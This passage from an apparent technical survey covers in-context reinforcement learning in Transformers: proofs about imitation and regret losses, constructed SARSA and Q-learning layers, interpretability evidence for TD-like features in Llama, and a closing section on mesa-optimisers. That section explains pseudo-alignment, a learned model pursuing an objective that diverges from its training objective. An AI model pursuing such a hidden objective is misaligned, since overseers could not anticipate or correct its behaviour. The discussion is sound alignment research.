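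*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) analyses several methods of supervised pretraining for control in a single framework. One algorithm interacts with each training task to produce a history, and an expert labels every step of that history with an action. Training maximises the log-likelihood that the network assigns to the expert's actions given the history so far. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the algorithm that produced the history. In decision-pretrained Transformers (Lee et al., 2023), the expert knows the task and always gives the best action for it.

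As in the earlier Bayesian argument, imitating an expert that knows the task leads to Thompson sampling. After a history $h$, the network chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one:

$$\pi(a\mid h,s)=\sum_m P(m\mid h)\,\mathbf 1\big[a=a^*_m(s)\big],$$

where $a^*_m(s)$ is the best action in state $s$ of task $m$. If there are two possible tasks with different best actions, and the history makes one of them 80% likely, the network chooses that task's best action 80% of the time. It therefore explores while it is uncertain, even though the expert never explored.

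The histories can come from a poor algorithm, because the expert's labels don't depend on how the histories arose. Algorithm distillation lacks this advantage. But Thompson sampling generally isn't Bayes-optimal, so even a perfect minimiser of this loss can get less expected reward than a Bayes-optimal policy.

Lin and colleagues prove that a network that maximises the likelihood exactly earns nearly as much as the policy it imitates. Over $T$ steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the difference in expected total reward is, with high probability, at most

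$$cT^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(NT/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $n$ is the number of training histories, and $N$ measures the size of the class of networks. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best network in the class is from the imitated policy, and $\mathcal R$ measures how much the training histories differ from those the imitated policy would produce.

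$\mathcal R$ can be enormous. If the histories came from random choices among five arms, and the imitated policy always put all its probability on one arm, then after 200 steps $\mathcal R$ would be $5^{200}$, or about $10^{140}$. Lin and colleagues took half the histories in their five-arm experiment from Thompson sampling itself, which keeps $\mathcal R$ at 2 or below.

To show that $\varepsilon$ can be small, they constructed Transformers that approximate three known algorithms. LinUCB, for bandits whose rewards are a linear function of the action's features, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward. The Transformer that approximates it needs roughly $\sqrt T$ layers, as does the one for Thompson sampling on the same kind of bandit. UCB-VI uses similar bonuses to plan in tasks with states, and its Transformer needs $2H+8$ layers for episodes of $H$ steps.

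The theorem applies to any exact maximiser of the likelihood, whatever its weights. The constructed weights only show that the class of networks contains a good imitator. Wang, Chandra and Zhang object, correctly, that nobody has shown training would find these weights, but the theorem only requires training to find some exact maximiser. It assumes that gradient training does so, and this has not been proved.

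The bound is also far too weak to explain the experiments. Lin and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer on 100,000 histories of LinUCB, each with 200 steps and ten available actions. On new bandits, the network's regret, meaning the reward it missed by not always taking the best action, was close to LinUCB's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the statistical error in the theorem would fall to the level of LinUCB's guarantee only with about $10^{18}$ histories.

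In the five-armed experiment, the network was trained with the best arm as its label and ended up with about the same regret as Thompson sampling. Both had higher regret than UCB. One would expect this from a network trained to match the expert's actions rather than to earn reward.

### Penalising regret

Park and colleagues, in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), trained networks without an expert. Their setting is online learning. In each round the learner makes a decision $\pi_t$, then sees a vector of costs $\ell_t$ and pays $\langle\ell_t,\pi_t\rangle$. Regret here is the total it paid minus what the best fixed decision would have cost:

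$$\mathrm{Regret}=\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\ell_t,\pi_t\rangle-\min_\pi\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\ell_t,\pi\rangle.$$

For one layer of linear attention, they found weights that are a global optimum of a loss built from squared regret. At these weights the attention scores don't depend on the costs, so every past round counts equally and the decision is a linear function of the summed costs. This leads to follow-the-regularised-leader, or FTRL, which chooses

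$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\pi\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\langle\ell_i,\pi\rangle+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi\|^2\Big).$$

The sum favours the decision that would have had the lowest total loss so far (the "leader"), and the penalty stops the learner from committing too strongly to it. If the size of a decision is not limited, the solution is $-\eta\sum_{i\le t}\ell_i$.

A small example shows how this loss differs from an ordinary RL objective. Suppose there are two rounds, a decision is a number between −1 and 1, and each cost is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner starts at 0 and then plays $-\eta\ell_1$. If the two costs have the same sign, the best fixed decision would have earned 2 and the learner earns $\eta$, so its regret is $2-\eta$. If the signs differ, its regret is $\eta$. The average squared regret is

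$$\tfrac12(2-\eta)^2+\tfrac12\eta^2,$$

which is smallest at $\eta=1$. The average regret without the square is 1 for every $\eta$. In general, the network can't affect the cost of the best fixed decision, so minimising average regret is the same as minimising average cost. An ordinary objective would therefore have no preference among these learners. FTRL wins only because squaring penalises large regrets more than small ones.

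The regret loss doesn't prescribe an algorithm, and Park and colleagues prove a result about its minimiser. But this loss differs from the one in the hypothesis, and the problem is easier than RL in two ways. The learner sees how well every option would have done, so it doesn't need to explore, and its decisions don't affect what happens next.

With softmax attention, Park and colleagues show only that a stationary point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, can lead to FTRL. A follow-up, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), studies decisions that are probabilities over actions and finds that a stationary point matches smoothed fictitious play with a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$. Smoothed fictitious play favours actions that have done well so far but keeps some randomness.

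The follow-up also trains on swap regret, which compares the learner with one that consistently replaced each action with another, such as playing B every time the learner played A. A stationary point of that loss mirrors a classical algorithm by Blum and Mansour. As with the norm of the expected update, a stationary point could be a poor solution, so these extensions are weaker than the theorem for linear attention.

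### SARSA and actor-critic updates

The next two results are about full RL problems, with states and delayed rewards. Liang and Lai, in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, constructed a single linear-attention layer that performs SARSA, a version of TD learning for control. SARSA estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, and updates the weights by

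$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(r_{i+1}+\gamma w^\top\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})-w^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\big)\,\phi(s_i,a_i).$$

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. As its estimates improve, so do its actions.

The prompt contains 20 transitions and the current $w$, and the network outputs the new $w$. The layer works much like the chain-of-thought construction for TD, with attention scores equal to TD errors. An outside program chooses every action. It calculates the action values from $w$, acts in the task for another 20 steps and builds the next prompt. The Transformer's own parameters stay frozen throughout.

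The same kind of layer can perform an actor-critic update, which adjusts two sets of weights. The critic's weights estimate state values, and the actor's weights determine the probability of each action. When an action leads to a positive TD error, the update makes that action more likely.

For training, Liang and Lai compute the correct SARSA update and penalise the network's distance from it:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big\|\mathrm{TF}_\theta-w_{\mathrm{SARSA}}\big\|^2\Big].$$

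The constructed weights bring this loss to exactly zero with a single layer, so they are global minimisers without requiring infinite depth. Multiplying one matrix by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the minimisers form a curve. Liang and Lai prove that gradient flow converges exponentially to a point on this curve if it starts close enough.

The proof asks what happens when the weights are slightly off the curve. Let $U$ be the error in the matrix that computes attention scores and $W$ the error in the matrix that writes the result. The output then differs from the teacher's by

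$$\frac{\alpha}{c}\,R\,U\tilde w+c\,W b+W\hat\Sigma\,U\tilde w,$$

where $\tilde w$ is $w$ with a 1 in front, and $R$, $b$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are averages over the context. The last term multiplies two small errors, so it hardly matters near the curve. If the first two terms together can't vanish for any error that points away from the curve, the loss rises at least quadratically with distance. The gradient then satisfies $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge\mu\mathcal L$ for some $\mu>0$. Gradient flow reduces the loss at the rate $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$, so the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$. This is a local version of the gradient dominance condition from the supervised-learning proofs.

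Five conditions on the training data keep those two terms from vanishing:

1. Features, rewards and the weights $w$ in the prompt are bounded.
2. The weights $w$ vary in every direction. If every prompt contained $w=0$, the network couldn't learn how the update depends on $w$.
3. For every $w$, the transitions vary enough that any mistake in the score matrix affects the output.
4. The TD errors vary enough to expose any mistake in the other matrix. Near SARSA's solution the average update vanishes, so it helps to use many tasks with short runs.
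5. Mistakes in the two matrices don't cancel each other's effects.

Liang and Lai estimated the quantities in these conditions for their training tasks. The second, third and fourth conditions each require a positive quantity, and the estimates were 0.154, 0.043 and 0.0039. The fifth requires a measure of cancellation to be below 1, and the estimate was 0.885. The third condition must hold for every possible $w$, but they could test only 18 values.

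The conditions look reasonable, except that the weights must start extremely close to the curve. With these estimates and the largest possible features and rewards, the theorem's formula gives a region that extends less than 0.00002 from the curve. Training in the experiments began from small random weights, more than 3 units away. So the theorem explains why the target weights are stable under this loss, but not how training reached them.

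### How the trained network performed

In practice, training reached the target from far outside that region. Liang and Lai trained on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices agree up to scale, to measure how closely the result matched the construction. For the SARSA score matrix, the similarity rose from 0.411 after 100 tasks to 0.980 after 500 and 1.000 after 5,000.

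They then ran the frozen network on 100 unseen tasks. After 100 in-context updates, its policies earned an average discounted return of 0.41, compared with 0.42 for the SARSA teacher. The actor-critic network and its teacher both earned 0.39.

The SARSA network also did well on a 3×3 grid with a cliff in the middle, a task quite unlike its training tasks. After 100 in-context updates, it reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as the teacher. The best possible policy takes 4.50 steps, and random actions take 52.84. This is good evidence that the network had learned the update itself rather than something specific to random tasks.

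Two other experiments by Liang and Lai show how much performance depended on the prompt and architecture. The actor-critic prompt includes a vector, calculated beforehand by the designers, that describes how each action's probability responds to the actor's weights. In one experiment, Liang and Lai supplied only the chosen action's features instead, and the return levelled off at about 0.32, even after 15,000 training tasks. The network couldn't work out the missing vector because it depends on the features of all the available actions.

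The type of attention also mattered. The SARSA network earned 0.110 with one softmax head and 0.136 with two, while the teacher in that experiment earned 0.403. With ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, the network earned 0.219 with one head and 0.402 with two. Two ReLU heads can reproduce linear attention exactly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$.

The softmax failure contrasts with the value-estimation experiment of Xie, Chen and colleagues, in which a softmax network did learn a form of TD. That network was trained on value prediction and could learn a variant of TD that suited its attention. A network that has to match one exact update can't use a different variant, so a teacher can make learning harder as well as easier.

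### Q-learning and the cost of a sharp choice

SARSA's target uses the action the agent took next, so what it learns depends on how the agent behaves. Q-learning's target uses the next action with the highest estimated value. If the next state has two actions with estimated values 2 and 1, and the agent took the second, SARSA adds $\gamma\cdot1$ to the reward and Q-learning adds $\gamma\cdot2$. Q-learning can therefore learn a better policy than the one that collected its data.

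Mo and colleagues use a softmax attention layer to compare the actions available after each transition, then a linear attention layer to perform the update. Softmax can't take an exact maximum, so the network computes a weighted average of the values $q_a$, with weights proportional to $e^{q_a/\tau}$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ puts more weight on the best action. With values 2 and 1, the average is 1.73 at a temperature of 1 and 1.993 at 0.2. The resulting method is soft Q-learning, which approaches ordinary Q-learning as $\tau$ goes to zero.

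The loss is again the squared distance from a teacher's update. Mo and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges exponentially to a set of equivalent weights if it starts nearby, and work out how the temperature $\tau$ affects the speed. For their random tasks and low enough temperatures, the worst-case number of steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32 at the same learning rate.

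A rough argument explains the fifth power. Suppose the two best actions differ in value by $g$, and the better one has weight $p$. A small change in the sharpness of the attention changes the average value in proportion to $p(1-p)g^2$. If $g$ is much larger than $\tau$, then $p$ is almost 1 and the change has almost no effect. The network can therefore learn whether its attention is sharp enough only from near-ties, where $g$ is around $\tau$ or less. A fraction of about $\tau$ of transitions are near-ties, and the effect in each is about $\tau^2$. The loss squares the effect, which gives $\tau\cdot\tau^4=\tau^5$.

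The experiments are consistent with this account. The construction needs an attention scale of $1/\tau$. Mo and colleagues trained networks at several temperatures, with 20.48 million tasks each, and tested them on 512 unseen tasks with 20,000 steps of interaction.

| Temperature | Required scale | Learned scale | Error in copying the teacher | Teacher's difference from Q-learning | Return on unseen tasks |
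|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.003% | 10.0% | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.000 | 0.003% | 3.2% | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.992 | 0.004% | 0.64% | 0.488 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.174 | 0.076% | 0.20% | 0.483 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the scale was still 18% too low, but the network's updates were almost perfect. An error in the scale matters only for near-ties, so a network can compute nearly the right update with clearly wrong weights.

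These networks had only six trainable blocks of weights, the restriction that the convergence theorem also uses. Mo and colleagues also trained a less restricted version, with 16 blocks, on 46.4 million tasks at a temperature of 0.2. After 25.6 million tasks, its scale had reached only 4.61 and the learning rate was very low. They then raised the learning rate and lowered it again in stages, and the scale finished at 4.95. The network's attention favoured the same action as Q-learning in 99.99% of transitions.

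### What the choice of loss decides

The five results differ in what the network has to match, and this largely determines what they can explain.

| Work | Training loss | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Log-likelihood of an expert's actions | Exact maximisers perform about as well as the imitated policy |
| Park and colleagues | Squared regret | A global optimum for one linear layer leads to FTRL |
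| *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* | Regret or swap regret | Stationary points match known algorithms |
| Liang and Lai | Distance from a SARSA or actor-critic update | Gradient flow converges from nearby weights |
| Mo and colleagues | Distance from a soft Q-learning update | Gradient descent converges from nearby weights, at a rate that depends on temperature |

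The last two proofs establish more about training than the minimiser theorems for value estimation do. They use an ordinary loss with known minimisers, work at a fixed depth, and show that nearby weights move towards the target. But the designers chose the algorithm in advance. If the teacher had used the residual gradient version of SARSA, a similar argument would presumably show the weights moving towards that algorithm instead. So these proofs can't explain why a network would learn one RL algorithm rather than another when nobody has chosen one for it.

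### Training on reward alone

The hypothesis needs a result about the weights of networks trained only to collect reward. The Bayes-optimality argument applies to the reward objective but does not describe the weights. Liang and Lai describe their theorems as the first convergence guarantees for in-context RL, and Mo and colleagues mention none for this kind of training in their review of earlier work.

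Networks usually turn scores into action probabilities with softmax, which never gives any action a probability of exactly 1. If the best policy always takes one particular action after some history, no finite weights achieve the highest return, so the loss has no exact minimiser.

The two-armed bandit with one paying arm illustrates this. Suppose the agent gets two pulls. Let $u$ be its score for repeating an arm that paid and $v$ its score for leaving an arm that didn't. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, its expected total reward is

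$$0.5+0.5\,\sigma(u)+0.5\,\sigma(v).$$

Raising either score always increases the total, so gradient ascent from any starting point moves towards a policy that learns from its first pull. The total approaches 1.5 without reaching it. In this tiny case, training on reward alone provably produces a learner, but only in the limit.

The argument works because each history has its own score. A Transformer, however, uses the same weights after every history, so a change that improves its choice after one history may worsen its choice after another. Its actions also determine what data it gets. In Norman and Clune's experiment, most RL² runs settled on the safe arm and stopped exploring. Anyone proving the general case would have to identify which tasks avoid that outcome.

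Training on reward also may not favour the algorithms in these constructions. Mo and colleagues reported a higher return at a temperature of 1 than at 0.2, although the lower temperature is much closer to Q-learning. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. But standard Q-learning that updates after every step, with a step size that shrinks as it revisits an action, earned 0.532 from the same amount of interaction, close to the 0.537 earned by an optimal policy that knows the task. The constructed weights therefore earn less reward than is possible. Training a network on return would tend to move it away from those weights if its architecture allowed something better, and the resulting weights might not implement any standard RL algorithm.

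## Do larger networks use the same algorithm?

Nobody has yet shown that a larger network learns from context by temporal difference (TD) learning, and at least one network seems to solve mazes without any standard RL algorithm. Researchers can easily check small linear networks by comparing their weights with the construction. A language model has billions of weights with no such readable pattern, so researchers study its behaviour and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

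There is good evidence that such networks perform better with more context, and some evidence for the stronger claim that a quantity inside them correlates with the TD error. There is very little evidence for the strongest claim, that they implement TD, meaning that they use such errors to correct their own value estimates. These three claims are easy to confuse.

### Performance that rises with context

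The broadest recent evidence about behaviour comes from language models. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a frozen model a task and a numerical score for each attempt. Each new prompt contained the earlier attempts and their scores, with an instruction to try something different or to aim for a higher score. In the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts, with only its own ratings of its steps as scores. When its attempts were independent, it solved 49%, even with an outside checker to pick out the correct ones.

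Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers appeared after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. Each attempt was scored by how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The score reached 0.59 over 200 attempts, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. This is good evidence that the model used the scores, though longer text can also raise them.

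Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test" because the model behaves as an RL algorithm would, but many different algorithms would pass this test. In the writing tasks, each attempt earns one score and nothing follows it, so there is no next state whose value could enter a TD target. A model that reused phrases from its high-scoring attempts would also improve, which would fit the conclusion of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* that a frozen language model mostly imitates its past attempts.

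They also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, an open model, using prompts that assigned high and low rewards to past attempts at random. In 29.1% of the heads, attention to an attempt correlated significantly with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The quality of the attempts can't explain this, because the rewards were random. The effects may be small, since with 500 observations per head a correlation of 0.09 is significant. The test shows that the model's attention depends on the rewards, but not what the model computes from them.

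AdA in 2023 and AMAGO in 2024 were early large networks trained with RL across many tasks, as the hypothesis requires. More recently, Jiang and colleagues trained a language model this way across successive attempts. Its improvement from one attempt to the next again supports only the claim about performance, because different algorithms could produce the same success rate.

### Signals that resemble TD errors

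The best-known evidence for TD inside a language model is from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025). Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B, which had been trained to predict text, with no RL training on these tasks.

In their two-step task, Llama first chose left or right, which led to one of two states but earned no reward. It then chose left or right again and received points, so the best first choice depended on later rewards. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random actions in the first seven episodes, and it often found the best policy. The 8B version did no better than chance.

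Demircan and colleagues then asked which simple algorithm best predicted Llama's choices. Q-learning did better than a short-sighted version that ignored future rewards, with a total negative log-likelihood of 2,729 compared with 2,864 (lower is better). The difference was statistically significant but small. On average, Q-learning gave each choice only about 2% to 3% more probability than the short-sighted version did.

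Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for TD errors inside Llama. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a separate one for each of Llama's 80 blocks, using activations from the residual stream, the vector of 8,192 numbers per token that each block reads and adds to. They also ran Q-learning on the same games and compared its TD errors with every feature.

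The best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The feature jumped at surprising events, including when the researchers changed the rewards or the transitions halfway through a game. The correlation may slightly overstate the match, because the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four transitions and chose four partly because it fitted the model's activations well.

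They then changed the TD feature and let the model continue. Setting it to zero lowered Llama's score and made its choices less like Q-learning. Zeroing a different feature in the same block, the one least correlated with the TD error, didn't make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 made features in later blocks correlate less with both action values and TD errors.

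So the feature matters for the task, which a correlation alone couldn't show. But the control was weak, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may also be unrelated to the game. A better control would be an equally active feature that encodes the reward, since deleting it should also hurt performance under almost any learning rule.

In a second task, Llama predicted the next actions of Q-learning agents from records of them moving around a 5×5 grid. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones. Some features correlated with the agents' TD errors at 0.75 or more, and zeroing four of these features made the predictions much worse. However, tracking a Q-learning agent's values helps predict its actions, whatever algorithm the predictor would use to choose its own.

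A reviewer suggested that Llama might just look up what happened in the best episode so far and repeat it. On the original grid, this rule made predictions very similar to Llama's. Demircan and colleagues then tested both on a 7×7 grid with a random starting point in each episode. The look-up rule's predictions stayed near chance, while Llama still learned to predict the actions. They concluded that Llama was "indeed doing TD learning".

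That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment ruled out only one alternative. The prompt gave the agent's coordinates at every step, and the goal stayed in one place. A network could infer where the goal was and predict a move towards it without learning any values by TD. Since states nearer the goal have higher values, such a network would still contain quantities that correlate with value.

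Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar correlations. Both models did worse than Llama on the two-step task, but their features matched TD errors about as well as Llama's did. So the match isn't specific to Llama, and a model can have TD-like features without learning the task well.

### Why a correlation doesn't identify the algorithm

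Many quantities correlate with the TD error because it is computed from them. In the two-state process from earlier, the TD error equals the reward when all the estimates are zero, and depends only on the next state when the estimates are correct. A feature that encoded only the reward would therefore correlate perfectly with the TD error at the start of learning, and one that encoded only the next state would do so at the end.

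A network can also produce TD errors without learning from them. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports neurons that predict whether a model will solve a problem, and others that track how this chance changes from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. These changes are TD errors by definition, but any model that revises its confidence as it works will produce them, even if it never uses them to correct an earlier estimate.

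The neurons that predict success seem important. Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of them in one early layer of a 7B model at a time. Averaged over four such layers, the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random neurons. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Even if the neurons are important, the values they predict concern the model's own chance of a correct answer, and the model didn't learn these values from rewards in the context.

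The same difficulty affects Demircan and colleagues' last task, which had no rewards. Llama read a random walk on a graph of 15 nodes, arranged in three communities, and predicted the next node. Its features matched the successor representation, which records how often the walk can expect to visit each node in future, with later visits counting for less. If $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, the successor representation is

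$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots$$

TD can learn $M$, and Llama's features correlated better with $M$ (0.62) than with $T$ (0.49). They also correlated with the TD errors for learning $M$ (0.60). But a network can also compute $M$ without TD, by counting transitions to estimate $T$ and then averaging over neighbours several times. And because the TD errors for $M$ contain rows of $M$, features that track $M$ will tend to correlate with the errors too.

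Zeroing the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy at predicting the next node from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%, because each node has four equally likely neighbours. Reaching it requires only information about which nodes are neighbours. One would therefore expect this drop if the feature carried that information, whether or not it was a TD error.

A simpler mechanism might explain how language models do such tasks. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) reported that a smaller Llama model's activations came to mirror the layout of a graph as it read a random walk. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* replies that a copying rule is enough. Under this rule, if B followed A earlier, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Consecutive nodes in a walk are always neighbours, so the rule always gives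 a valid step. Disabling the attention heads that carry out the rule greatly reduced performance.

Copying may not be the whole explanation. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found the layouts of both in the model's activations at once, which is hard to explain by copying alone. They think the model infers structure and copies in parallel. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't use such representations flexibly. None of this work tested the features Demircan and colleagues found, but it shows how much a network can do on a graph without TD.

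### A network that solved mazes another way

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) worked out in more detail what a network does instead. They used supervised learning to pretrain three-layer Transformers to predict the best action from a record of exploration. The networks were much smaller than a language model, but they used softmax attention, had to choose actions, and did not have weights or prompts designed for a proof about TD.

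One set of tasks used a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward. The network received each location as a vector of ten random numbers. Nearby locations had similar vectors, and the vectors changed from task to task. In new grids, the network performed almost as well as possible after encountering the reward once. Q-learning did clearly worse, even when trained repeatedly on the same data until it converged. The network also found shortcuts through places it had never visited, in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

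As the context grew, the network's activations came to form a map of the grid. The network had similar activations for places in the same position in different tasks, although their input vectors were unrelated. The map was nearly the same when Fang and Rajan removed the rewards, so the network was mainly learning the grid's layout.

The researchers tested for value learning by trying to read each state's value from the activations with a linear formula. This worked well in the grid, but it worked even better for a false value based on straight-line distance to the goal. Straight-line distance isn't the true number of steps, because the network could move only up, down, left or right. The apparent value was probably a by-product of the map rather than evidence of a value-based algorithm.

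The other tasks used mazes shaped like branching trees, with up to 127 states and a reward at the end of one branch. Here values were readable only within two or three steps of the reward, so they could not guide the network through the rest of the maze. The network's behaviour also differed from Q-learning's. Q-learning could not carry value to states that the exploration had passed through only on the way back from the reward. The network did better from such states, apparently because it could infer how to reverse a move.

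To test for planning, Fang and Rajan prevented the network from attending to states between its current position and the goal. A planner that traces the route when it has to act would need those states. The network still chose correctly in both kinds of task, so they concluded that it used neither standard model-free nor standard model-based RL. (Model-free methods learn values or actions directly, while model-based methods plan with a model of the task.)

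They propose that in the grid the network locates itself and the goal on its map, calculates the direction of the goal and moves that way. They propose that in the trees it marks the remembered transitions that lie on the path from the root to the reward. To choose an action, it checks whether its current state is on a marked transition. If so, it follows the path. Otherwise it moves back towards the root, which is the right action in all but six states of the largest maze. The network's final layer could still choose correctly when it attended only to memories of the current state that were on the marked path, but it did worse with those off the path.

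The case against TD is convincing for the grid but less clear for the trees, where the marks spread outwards from the reward over successive layers, much as value spreads backwards in dynamic programming. The planning test covered only what the network looked up when it had to act, so it doesn't rule out earlier planning among the stored memories. The conclusion that the network uses "no standard algorithm" may partly reflect standard computations being done at an unusual time.

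The result is consistent with the experiments on small linear networks. Every grid in Fang and Rajan's experiments had the same layout, so the network could store it in its weights. When all tasks shared the same transition probabilities, in-context TD didn't emerge in the linear networks either. Fang and Rajan also trained their network on correct actions rather than values, so the training didn't directly require it to estimate values.

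### What would show that the computation is TD

The most direct test would be to change one internal value estimate and check whether the others change as they would under TD. In the earlier example, the current state's estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 6, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. A researcher could raise the next state's estimate to 8 inside the network without changing the prompt. For Monte Carlo learning, suppose the observed return is 8.

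| Learning rule | Current state's new estimate without the edit | With the edit | Later change to the next state's estimate, with the edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TD | 5.14 | 5.32 | 0 |
| Residual gradient | 5.14 | 5.32 | −0.29 |
| Monte Carlo | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |

A network that calculates directions on a map should not show this pattern either. The test therefore distinguishes TD from the alternatives even when their predictions are similar without the edit. Repeating the test with edits of different sizes would show whether the response grows in proportion to the edit, as it should if the network uses TD.

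Some TD networks don't store a separate estimate for each state. In the layered construction, the context columns hold TD errors, so a researcher would have to edit those instead. In the worked two-state example, both errors are 0.25 after the first layer. Raising A's error to 0.35 should raise A's estimate after the second layer from 1.25 to 1.35 and leave B's at 0.25. A researcher could try the method on this network first, since the right answer is known.

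Demircan and colleagues' interventions were less specific. If the feature they multiplied by −10 were the error that drives learning, rewarded actions should have become less attractive, whereas a drop in correlations could come from many kinds of damage. They acknowledge that they didn't find the circuit that computes the feature, and suggest tracing it by path patching, which replaces the signals passing between particular parts of a network.

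Related work shows that parts of this programme are feasible. Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied late-layer activations from one run into another, which transferred almost all of the model's preference for one graph. Adding a particular vector also pushed predictions towards a chosen graph, while control vectors of the same size did not. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traced small circuits in a two-layer network and restricted the network to slightly altered versions of them. The network kept much of its performance, which is evidence that the circuits were enough to do the task.

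A positive result in Llama would show that learning to predict text can produce TD, but it would provide little evidence about the hypothesis, because Llama wasn't trained on an RL loss. It would be better to test a network trained only on reward or value prediction, on tasks with delayed rewards and varied transitions. Varied transitions would keep the network from relying on a fixed map, and delayed rewards would make TD's predictions differ from those of a short-sighted rule.

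## Is a network that learns from context a mesa-optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is an optimiser. The in-context temporal difference (TD) network clearly qualifies only if the term includes any network that learns from its context. Under stricter definitions, the answer depends on what counts as search and on which task is in the prompt. The question matters for AI safety because a model with its own objective could pursue that objective competently in situations that training never covered.

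### The original definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or similar options for ones that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because a person optimised its design, but the cap itself runs no search.

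Training is an optimiser too, since it searches through parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective, which in RL is usually expected return. If the trained model is also an optimiser, the criterion it uses to choose its outputs is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but training finds the mesa-objective, which can be any criterion that worked well on the training tasks.

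The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. During training, an agent that seeks red things scores as well as one that seeks doors, but it can fail in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the designers want.

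*Risks from Learned Optimization* names RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* as work that "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". It does not call RL² a mesa-optimiser. It attributes the claim that the network runs its own learning procedure to the researchers who trained it, and predicts mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

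### Why varied tasks might favour it

Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. Training has a budget $P$ of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of options under consideration. It can spend $f(x)$ of this budget on building a model that does $x$ bits of optimisation itself whenever it meets a task. The rest goes into tuning the model's behaviour directly, and has to cover $N$ tasks that each need a different policy. Training then picks the $x$ that maximises

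$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For example, let $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With two tasks, the best $x$ is 1, and the model's own optimisation supplies 1 of the 50.5 bits that each task receives. With 20 tasks, the best $x$ is 10, and the model's own optimisation supplies all 10 bits that each task receives. The balance shifts because direct tuning is divided among the tasks, while a general procedure works on all of them.

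Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it partly fits the results on in-context TD. The TD weights didn't emerge when Wang, Blaser and colleagues kept the transition probabilities or the features the same in every task, though they did emerge in later experiments that used the same one-hot features throughout. The weights are also a compact way to handle many tasks, with only nine of 162 entries nonzero.

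Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a general procedure. It moves in small steps, so each part of the procedure must improve performance before the rest exists. This can fail, as in Norman and Clune's safe-arm bandit, where exploring didn't increase reward until the network could use what it found.

### The narrower meaning in work on Transformers

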